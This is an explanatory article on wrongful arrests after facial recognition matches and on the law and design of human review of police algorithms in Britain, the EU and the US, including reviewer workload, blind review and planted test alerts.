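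In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Facial recognition had returned him as a possible match, and the woman picked him out after a detective put his picture in a photo line-up. Comparing his height with her statement could have stopped the arrest, and his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent two days in jail before prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

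At least three groups of people could have stopped Thames Valley Police from arresting Alvi Choudhury: the operator who saw the match, the investigator who took it up, and the officers who compared his face with the footage. The burglar's apparent age and lighter skin should have prompted someone to find out where Choudhury had been on the day of the burglary. Choudhury's beard, which the burglar lacked, proves little, since a man can grow one in a few weeks. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded London's super-recogniser unit, told New Statesman that Thames Valley had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them. Neville trains such officers and so has an interest in their use. Going by the test results, the super-recognisers would have been more likely than most people to reject the match, but they would still have been judging the same two faces, whereas asking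 about Choudhury's movements would have given the police new information.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Several more cases have become public since, including those of Lipps and Jalil Richardson. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union also collect cases. These counts include only people who found out that software was involved and then told a lawyer or a journalist. They leave out anyone who pleaded guilty to go home sooner or never learned how the police got their name. A low count could therefore mean that wrongful arrests are rare or that they are hard to discover. Calculating a rate would also require the number of arrests that followed a match, and American police forces don't publish a national total.

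Britain has a similar gap. Big Brother Watch pointed to the inspectorate's finding that forces do not always record how they use retrospective searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

### What inspectors found in Britain

The inspectorate's November 2026 report suggests that Choudhury's case was part of a wider problem. According to the passages LBC quotes, experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the technology so heavily that it led to "inappropriate investigative action". Biometric Update reports that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search.

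Training has not closed the gap. Existing courses are mostly for the operators who run searches on the Police National Database, not for the investigators who receive the results. A Home Office survey published alongside the inspection found problems even among operators. Of the 779 database users surveyed (13 per cent of those eligible), nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirements for evidence of identification or weren't sure.

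With so few replies, these shares may not hold for all of the roughly 6,000 users. People who answer a survey about facial recognition may well know more about it than those who don't. The survey also left out investigators who only receive matches, and they have usually had less training. The true level of misunderstanding could therefore be higher, though staff with complaints may also have been keener to reply.

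HMICFRS called the tool potentially "valuable and proportionate" and did not recommend that police stop using it. It said that the tool helps forces identify suspects, missing people and the dead quickly. The tool has also reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. That spares some innocent people from having their faces shown nationwide, but it also means that police rely less on recognition by the public. Viewers who ring the police after an appeal often know the person in the picture, and people are good at recognising faces they know, whereas an operator looking at a list of candidates is comparing the faces of strangers.

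Evidence of the tool's benefits is thin. Forces generally could not show the inspectors that retrospective searches had improved their performance. Figures Neville obtained for the Metropolitan Police show that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images between April 2024 and March 2025. Facial recognition accounted for 2,126 of these, about a fifth, and people identified the rest. The figures don't include how many identifications in either group were wrong, so they don't show which method is better.

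The inspectors also looked at bias. Earlier tests had found that the database's software gave more false matches for some demographic groups at the setting then in use. The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether this had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To find out, inspectors would need to know which arrests began with a match, which of those were mistaken, and whether fairer software would have returned a different face from the same search. Many forces cannot tell from their records which arrests began with a match.

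### Whether a human check excuses a bad tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Governments, he argues, adopt controversial tools on the condition that a person will supervise them, but people are mostly unable to supervise them as the policies expect. The condition then gives the public false reassurance and lets the agency adopt a tool without showing that it is fit to use. When something goes wrong, the officer who approved the output takes the blame, while those who built and bought the software can say that it was only advisory.

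British experience fits this argument quite well. The Home Office relies on the human step when it says that facial recognition is not automated decision making, as Thames Valley Police did when they said that the technology had not determined Choudhury's arrest. In the experiments above, people made many mistakes when comparing faces, and more when the software had made one first. An assurance that an officer reviewed the match is therefore weak evidence that the match was right.

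Green's critics can accept all this and still want the check. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray watched, officers rejected 16 alerts, and without that check the police would have tried to stop up to 16 more people. Removing a weak check would not take the tool out of use. Green wants agencies to prove that both the tool and its supervision work before they adopt it, so he does not favour unsupervised software either. He and his critics disagree about how useful a weak check is until agencies have that proof.

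Part of the answer depends on whether the promise of a check leads to more use of the tool. Let $N$ be the number of matches that police would act on if nobody checked them, $w$ the share that are wrong, and $k$ the share of wrong matches that the check catches. The number of wrongful actions is then

$$W = N\,w\,(1-k)$$

If the check catches 40 per cent of wrong matches, it cuts wrongful actions by 40 per cent, as long as the police make the same number of searches. But if the reassurance leads them to make two-thirds more searches, the extra searches cancel the benefit. British forces made about 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024 and now make more than 300,000 a year, a rise of at least a fifth. Confidence in human review explains at most part of that rise. On these figures, a check that caught 40 per cent of errors would still leave fewer wrongful arrests than no check at all. But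 if ministers would never have approved the tool without the promise of a check, every wrongful arrest that follows is a result of that promise, to be weighed against the crimes the tool helps to solve.

The critics' best point is that Green's evidence counts mainly against one kind of oversight, in which a person looks at the software's answer and agrees or disagrees. The officers who failed Lipps and Williams could have found the mistakes by checking the bank records, phone data and victim's description available to them. Detectives already know how to obtain such evidence. If a rule required them to do so before an arrest, a supervisor could see from the file whether they had complied. Green's objection would still apply to any force that adopted such a rule but did not enforce it.

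## What the law reserves for a human

A rule that detectives must find independent evidence before an arrest would probably have protected Angela Lipps and Trevis Williams. But European and British law mostly restricts decisions that software makes alone, and leaves fairly open how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. American courts look at what the officer knew when making the stop or arrest.

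### When software may decide alone

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to write into national law by May 2018, covers most police tools that process personal data. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, as an arrest does. But a member state may pass a law allowing such decisions if it includes safeguards, at minimum the person's right to human intervention. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as a face template that identifies someone, the law must also include suitable protection for that use.

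The EU's 2024 AI Act is stricter about a few uses. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the data, according to the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. Even with authorisation, police can't base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. London's general watchlist would be hard to fit within these exceptions.

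Article 5 also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, points out that forecasts of places are neither banned nor "high risk" under the Act unless they indirectly profile individuals. The Act would therefore mostly not cover the feedback loops that researchers simulated with Oakland's drug records. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, thinks place forecasts need regulation because biased records can produce biased forecasts.

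The Act imposes extra duties, such as human oversight, on police and others who use tools it labels "high risk". These tools include retrospective facial recognition, which has its own rule in Article 26(10). Police who use it to search for a suspect or convicted offender must get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or another authority whose decision binds them. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover the kind of search that first gave police Alvi Choudhury's name. As with live systems, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

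This rule does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems in biometrics and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 5 keeps its original date (*Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*).

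| EU rule | What it restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Now, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Live facial recognition in public; predicting offenders solely from profiles | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a biometric identification that two people have not confirmed | From 2 December 2027 |
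| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Retrospective biometric searches | From 2 December 2027 |

The Act already restricts live cameras, which now produce few false alerts in London, but it does not yet restrict the retrospective searches behind most of the known wrongful arrests. Until December 2027, the older directive and national law mainly govern those searches. Some police systems may have longer to comply, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make tools already in use meet its requirements.

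Britain now allows police to automate more decisions. Previously, they could make a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a law required or authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* relaxed this rule for most data, and the police provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026 as sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. A force may now use software to make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

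The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, which include biometric data that police use to identify someone. Software could therefore order an arrest based on a face match only if a law required or authorised it, or if the suspect explicitly consented, which few suspects would do. Number plates and ordinary crime records usually fall outside this category. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* criticised the equivalent change to Britain's general data protection rules for removing people's protection against automated decisions except where sensitive data are involved.

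Police can also skip all four safeguards where this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, or for certain other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A prompt review may put right a mistaken penalty notice, but it can't undo a night spent in a cell. The exemption does not lift the restriction on sensitive data, so police can't use it to avoid the rule on face matches.

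These are data protection rules, so they protect people whose personal data a system uses. A gunshot alert probably involves no personal data unless police link it to someone, but an officer may still stop whoever is standing at the location.

### What counts as human involvement

A constable carries out an arrest whatever the software suggested, so a force will rarely concede that the arrest was a solely automated decision. The dispute is usually about whether the human involvement was "meaningful", a word the British statute does not define. The statute requires anyone deciding this to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. That factor may help when the software scores someone's risk of offending, but it is little help with a face match, where the problem is whether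 the reviewer checked the match properly.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to the general data protection rules by LOTI, a London councils' technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, requires a review to be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". European data protection regulators used the same phrase in 2017, adding that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who sees only two photographs and has no time to ask for anything else would have trouble meeting that standard.

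Under section 50D, ministers may make regulations declaring whether human involvement in particular cases is meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to require independent evidence, or to declare that a quick look at a screen is enough.

The fullest judicial account of what a reviewer must do comes from a case about airline passenger data. Airlines send booking details to a national passenger information unit in each EU country, whose software compares them with police databases and with pre-set criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing this system. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) upheld the underlying directive but read strict conditions into it.

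The judges reasoned that automated analysis of unverified booking data was bound to make mistakes. According to European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, individual human review found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified.

The court concluded that staff must review every match by non-automated means, looking for discrimination as well as error. They may pass a match to the police only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Member states must give reviewers clear rules, and each unit must set objective criteria for the review and keep records of it. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the police must prefer the reviewer's. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, and a judge must be able to examine the actual criteria.

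*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that an error rate of five in six should have been enough to show that the system was unsuitable. Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the court's reply that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human verification. That is a lot to rest on human review, given how badly people did in the face-matching experiments. Still, the passenger reviewers clearly did not approve every match, and people find it easier to doubt software that is usually wrong. The error rate does not show how many of the matches they accepted were correct.

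The judges also held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the reason and the passenger has little basis for a challenge.

The exact scope of this prohibition is debatable, according to Verfassungsblog. A model that is fixed after training and testing does not change its own criteria, so the court's wording may not cover it. But its results can be just as hard to explain as those of a model that does, and most face recognition software is fixed in this way. The ruling interprets one directive, on passenger records. It rests on fundamental rights that also apply to other police systems, but a court would have to decide how much of the ruling applies to them.

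For facial recognition, Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets out a more mechanical test. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, in the text that Blue Note Logic's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces. If one reviewer catches a share $k$ of wrong matches, and the two make their mistakes independently, together they catch

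$$1-(1-k)^2$$

Two reviewers who each catch 40 per cent of incorrect matches would together catch 64 per cent. If each also wrongly rejected 15 per cent of correct matches, together they would reject about 28 per cent. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer knows that the first has approved the match, or if both mistake the same resemblance for a match. The word "separately" should therefore mean more than two signatures.

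Police may not have to follow the two-person check even in 2027. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police from the check while still requiring it of private companies.

A British court has found that a human check does not make up for untested software. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The police had used the cameras openly, although POST summarises the case as a ruling on covert use. The court's main objection was that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to look for them. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The force argued that an officer checked every match before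 anyone acted, but the judges did not think this was enough, partly because people also make mistakes, especially in identifying faces.

### Whether an alert can justify a stop or an arrest

American police need *reasonable suspicion* to detain someone briefly, which means specific facts, rather than a hunch, suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. To make an arrest, they need *probable cause*, or facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed an offence. Judges refuse to turn either standard into a percentage, so a match score or precision figure can't automatically meet it.

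A database entry is sometimes enough to justify a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck. The Supreme Court found it reasonable to assume that the owner was driving, as long as nothing suggested otherwise. Unlike in Denise Green's case, the deputy had the right plate.

The camera on the San Francisco patrol car photographed Green's Lexus at about 11.15 at night, and the software misread its plate as a wanted number. The picture was too dark and blurred for the officers to read. They had a prisoner with them, so they radioed the hit to colleagues. A dispatcher checked the misread number and confirmed that it was wanted. Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw that the first three characters of Green's plate matched. He knew the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck, and he waited behind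 her at a red light, but he did not read the rest of her plate before ordering her to pull over.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the federal appeals court treated it as established that an unconfirmed plate hit does not by itself provide reasonable suspicion. San Francisco trained its officers to compare the plate by eye and to confirm that it was wanted, but officers in this case had done only the second check. Judge Sessions wrote that the mismatch between the truck and the Lexus arguably called for more investigation, particularly with a system that often made such mistakes.

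The case is limited authority. The city did not dispute the point about unconfirmed hits, so the judges did not have to settle an argument over it. A city with a much more accurate plate reader might well contest it. The judges also overturned a ruling in the city's favour without finding that Kim had broken the law, and left a jury to decide whether the stop was reasonable.

Gunshot alerts raise a different problem, because even a correct one doesn't identify who fired. If one of ten people on a street fired, officers relying only on the alert have a one-in-ten chance of picking the right person. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the scene of an alert in Peoria, Illinois. Emergency callers had also reported shots, and the court questioned whether a single alert alone would have been enough. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), Wisconsin's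 Supreme Court upheld a search by officers who arrived within about a minute and found only one man, who hurried away and seemed to be hiding something at his side. Both courts relied on what people had seen or heard as well as the alert. Neither ruling supports searching someone merely because alerts are common in the area, which some Chicago officers had treated as part of their reason for a search.

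Washington, Colorado and Alabama do not allow a facial recognition match to be the sole basis for probable cause. Police can satisfy this rule too easily by adding a photo line-up that depends on the match, as in Jalil Richardson's case. Maryland's 2024 law is better because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. Three years earlier, officers in Oklahoma had arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant that followed a false match. Her lawyers, cited by Eurasia Review, say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail. Detroit accepted a similar restriction on line-ups in a legal settlement.

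Virginia law bars police from including a facial recognition match in the sworn statement they use to obtain a warrant. This stops a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it may also hide why police showed a witness the suspect's photograph. A judge who knew that the name came from a match could ask what else connected the suspect to the crime.

Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer in England and Wales generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect someone of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. In the 1990s, the House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* that the arresting officer must personally have grounds for suspicion. A briefing can provide them, but a bare order from a superior can't. Telling a constable only that "the system has flagged him" is closer to giving an order than to providing grounds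 for suspicion.

No statute settles whether a face match can supply those grounds. The requirement that London officers make further enquiries before an arrest comes from police policy. Western Australia's published policy is firmer, according to Eurasia Review, because under it a live alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power. Such policies also don't cover the most common result of a live alert, a conversation. British officers may question anyone without suspecting them, and people are generally free to refuse and walk on. Shaun Thompson's experience suggests that refusing can be difficult when officers believe a computer has recognised you.

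The British government has promised a facial recognition law. It consulted until February 2026 and set out plans for guardrails and oversight in early November. In June, however, POST still described the existing rules as a mixture of common law, general legislation, codes and police policy. In his response to the consultation, Gikay proposed that software for recognising clothes or vehicles should only support human decisions and never be the sole basis for intervening. Unless the new law also requires independent evidence, police could meet that condition by having an officer agree with the software.

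### When a match outranks a birth certificate

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. In late 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, that officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of someone's status. Thompson added that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner.

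This is an opponent's account of what officials told his committee. It is a good reason to demand the written policy, but it doesn't prove that officers routinely act this way. If they did, the practice would be hard to defend. A face match can link someone to a record, but the record may be out of date or belong to a lookalike. American courts generally expect officers to consider clear evidence of innocence when they assess probable cause, and a birth certificate is independent evidence that can expose a false match. The passenger-records ruling would require European police to give the human review priority over the machine's result.

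### Machines and the use of force

The main rules on police use of force assume that a person is using it and do not mention autonomous machines. English law allows "a person" to use force that is reasonable in the circumstances. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the US Supreme Court judged force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. United Nations principles from 1990 permit intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A machine would have to judge whether a threat was imminent and whether less force would stop it, often within seconds of a person dropping a weapon or raising their hands.

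POST quotes guidance on police AI from Interpol and a UN research institute, which calls for systems that "ensure that humans remain in charge during use", but the guidance has no legal force. The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses does not include weapons. So far, police have controlled armed robots remotely, as in Dallas in 2016, when officers killed a gunman with explosives on a robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

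For now, alerts mostly affect the use of force by changing what officers expect to find. In Green's case, at least four officers drew their guns on a woman who obeyed every order and showed no sign of being armed. The appeals court considered the force separately from the stop and held that a jury could find it excessive. On that reasoning, the officers would have had to justify their force even if the plate reading had been correct.

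### An officer who approves every alert

Suppose an officer reviews 200 facial recognition alerts, spends three seconds on each, and approves them all. In Britain, a lawyer for someone arrested after one of these alerts could argue that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. If a court agreed, and treated the approval as the decision to arrest, the decision would count as solely automated. Because it used biometric data, it would be unlawful unless some other law authorised it.

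The approval rate would not prove the argument, because a careful officer would also approve nearly every alert from a system as precise as London's. A three-second review is better evidence, but people can sometimes see at a glance that two faces differ. A court would learn more from whether the officer could reject an alert, what information the officer had, and whether anyone expected a rejection. The force could also reply that approving an alert only sent a constable to talk to someone, and that the constable then made a separate decision to arrest. That reply is convincing only if the constable learned something new before making the arrest.

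The lawyer has a further argument under EU law. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. It held that, under the EU's general data protection rules, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If judges read the police directive in the same way, a match that officers always follow could count as the decision, even if an officer took the final step. The two-person check would help the lawyer less, since two officers could each spend three seconds on the same pair of faces. Whether that counted as verification would depend on how strictly a court read the word.

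An American court would care less whether someone had pressed a button to approve the alert. Approval adds no fact about the suspect, so it can't turn a weak match into probable cause. But officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them. Sessions wrote that if the officer in the camera car had looked at Green's plate and wrongly confirmed the match, Sergeant Kim could reasonably have relied on the confirmation. A careless confirmation may therefore protect the officer who makes the stop without protecting the person stopped.

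In any of these courts, the lawyer would need to know how the officer had reviewed the alerts. EU passenger units must document each individual review so that others can check whether it was lawful. Sections 50A to 50D of the British Act contain no matching duty to record how long a reviewer looked at an alert or how often they disagreed with the software. Without such records, some of the people with the strongest cases may never learn that they have grounds for a challenge.

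## How to design the human check

A court can judge a review more easily if the police decided in advance what the reviewer had to do. National guidance in Britain leaves much of this undecided. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which defines terms for forces in England and Wales, calls the review of a live facial recognition alert "adjudication". Officers must consider what may have caused a software error, such as glare or a covered face, but the definition gives no method for comparing the camera image with the watchlist image. Under the College's *Live facial recognition*, each force writes its own instructions for what happens after an alert.

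### Where the check goes

Most checking should happen before officers approach anyone, but mistakes can also happen afterwards. Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's in south London when staff compared him with a picture on a phone, took his shopping and told him to leave. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), the store's facial recognition system had flagged someone else, and Sainsbury's said staff had approached the wrong person. A reviewer at a screen might not have prevented this, because the alert itself may have been correct.

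Police run the same risk when one officer reviews an alert and another makes the stop. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025), written for a trial at ports, an immigration officer who agrees with a match sends a description of the passenger to a colleague. "Man in a grey coat" may fit several people in a queue, so it would be safer to send the picture the camera has just taken. The colleague can first check whether this is the person in the picture, which is fairly easy because the clothes are the same, and then whether that person is on the watchlist. Staff had a picture in Rajah's case and still got it wrong, so the officer should also ask for a name.

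### How sure police need to be

The rule that separated sending a patrol from making an arrest applies here too. Police should act only if the probability $p$ that an alert is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the harm of wrongly acting and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the harm of wrongly holding back. A procedure has to apply the rule to each action separately, because the alternative to an armed stop is rarely to do nothing. Suppose a school's gun-detection camera gives an alert that is 10 per cent likely to be right, roughly the precision of New York's subway scanners. The weights below are invented, with a wasted visit counting as 1.

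| Action | Harm if there is no gun | Harm of holding back if there is one | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an officer to look | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Stop the student at gunpoint now | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Stop the student at gunpoint after reports of shots | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The alert easily justifies sending someone to look, but it is far from enough to justify the armed stop. Pointing guns at an innocent student is much worse than a wasted visit, partly because officers may shoot. Holding back from the armed stop also risks less harm than ignoring the alert, because an officer is already on the way. The 25 covers only the harm a gunman might do in the extra minute it takes to look. Reports of shots make that minute far more dangerous and the alert more likely to be right.

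Raising the probability of a gun from 10 per cent to 80 per cent means raising the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, which takes evidence 36 times as likely to appear if there is a gun as if there isn't. Another alert from the same camera half a second later adds almost nothing, because a crisp packet that looked like a gun in the first image will still look like one in the next. A guard who can clearly see the student's hands could supply the evidence if guards in that position report a gun 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 2.5 per cent of the time when there isn't.

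Commanders should set the weights in advance, because a reviewer with 20 seconds doesn't have time to. The dispatcher should also tell officers how reliable the alert is. An officer who hears only "man with a gun" may arrive with a weapon drawn, turning a visit to check the alert into an armed stop.

### The removal test

The removal test is a question from Eurasia Review: without the machine's suggestion, what would still connect the person to the offence? In Angela Lipps's case, only a detective's opinion, formed after the match, would have remained. Police in Jacksonville treated search results that were only leads as probable cause, according to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

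Detroit adopted a version of the test in a 2024 settlement over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Detectives may not base a photo line-up on a face match alone, and a match plus the resulting line-up is not enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

Evidence passes the test if it would probably have come out differently had the match been wrong, even if police would never have looked for it without the match. Phone records would usually place an innocent lookalike somewhere else, but a witness in a line-up may well pick the lookalike.

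Some facts count as corroboration but add little. Suppose a retrospective match has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the suspect has a previous arrest for burglary. If every real burglar and one in five innocent people in the custody database have such an arrest, the probability rises only to 36 per cent. Suppose instead that the suspect's phone was on the victim's street at the time. If that would be true of the real burglar but only one innocent person in 10,000, the probability rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. A detective who only counted pieces of corroboration would give the two facts equal weight.

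For a live alert, the evidence has to show that the passer-by is the person on the watchlist. This evidence could be a name and date of birth, a tattoo described in the record, or a fingerprint.

### Comparing faces before seeing the answer

In the face-matching experiments, people who saw the software's answer leaned towards it. Fingerprint examiners have had the same problem. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a print that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings. The computer returned 20 candidates, and an examiner identified one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, as the source. Colleagues who knew this conclusion agreed with it. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2006 that the examiners had partly reasoned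 backwards, believing they saw details in the blurred print that they had seen in Mayfield's.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five experienced examiners each a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but told them the prints were from the Mayfield mistake. Although the sample is tiny, four of the five contradicted their own earlier judgement and no longer called the prints a match.

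Forensic scientists have since proposed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners write down what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. They may revise their notes later but must record the change. A detective could do the same with a CCTV still, noting the hairline, ears and apparent age before opening the list of candidates.

The reviewer of a live alert can't be fully blind to the score, because an alert appears only when the score is above the threshold, so hiding the score conceals only how far above it was. It may matter more to hide why the person is on the watchlist, because incriminating background information made an innocent face look more like the offender's in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), the system shows officers contextual information about why someone may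 be of interest. But officers need any warning about weapons before they approach, so the software should reveal the background as soon as the reviewer has recorded a judgement on whether the faces match.

### A second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer passes 30 per cent of false alerts. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will pass 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the second always copies the first, they still pass 30 per cent. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, they pass

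$$0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 19.5\%$$

The Home Office procedure for ports makes it easy for the second reviewer to copy the first. A police officer reviews the alert and refers it to an immigration officer only if it seems to match, so the immigration officer always knows that the police officer thought it did. Sending each alert to both officers at once would remove that hint and save time, but both would have to be available for every alert.

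Even reviewers who can't see each other's answers may make the same mistakes, because some strangers look very alike. Suppose half of false alerts show close lookalikes and half show poor matches, and each reviewer passes 55 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. Each reviewer then passes 30 per cent of false alerts overall, but both pass the same false alert about 15 per cent of the time, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent.

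The best evidence for blind review again comes from fingerprints. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 169 examiners compare about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of the pairs that came from different people. The researchers caught every false match by checking what other participants had independently decided about the same pair. Unlike reviewers of live facial recognition matches, the examiners were specialists and could take as long as they needed.

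### Planted errors

False alerts are now so rare that reviewers get little practice at spotting them. Greater Manchester Police say they have misidentified one person in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

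Airports counter this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. The screener gets practice and feedback, and the airport learns how many threats its staff miss.

British police already use planted subjects to test facial recognition. They can put officers and staff on a "Blue Watchlist" and have them walk past the cameras to measure how many the system detects. This does not test the reviewers, because these alerts are correct and a reviewer who approved every one would get a perfect score. To test reviewers, a force would have to show them a volunteer's face beside that of a lookalike. The software would have to withhold this alert from officers on the street and tell the reviewer it was a test after they had answered.

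Planting one false alert for every 20 real alerts would have given London about 104 planted alerts in the year when ten of its real alerts were false. If reviewers had caught 70 per cent of the planted alerts, the force would have known its catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Each reviewer would see too few planted alerts to be scored fairly, so individual reviewers would have to be tested in training.

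### Time, workload and refusal

A force can give reviewers more time by placing officers further past the camera. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, a person takes 30 seconds to reach officers 42 metres away, and reviewers can use that time to compare the faces. But the person may turn off or disappear into the crowd first. Faster software helps only if reviewers get the time it saves. Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, says it has cut the time to deliver an alert from nine seconds to four and will soon alert police directly about serious repeat offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. A person still has to decide whether the match is right, and officers may feel pressure to respond just as quickly.

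The reviewer's workload depends largely on the watchlist and the threshold. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) warns that pursuing the highest possible detection rate "can significantly increase unmanageable false alerts". The Home Office procedure allows one false alert per 1,000 faces, or ten an hour at a station where 10,000 people pass in that time. At two minutes each, checking them would take 20 minutes in total, but because alerts don't arrive evenly, another would come in during about 28 per cent of those checks. An alert that nobody has time to review should expire without action, so that officers don't act on unchecked alerts when the reviewer is busiest.

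Reviewers also have to care about the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check a machine's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the machine's known weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. Police can't skip the alerts that look easy, since each may lead to a stop, but they can rotate reviewers often and tell them how their decisions turned out.

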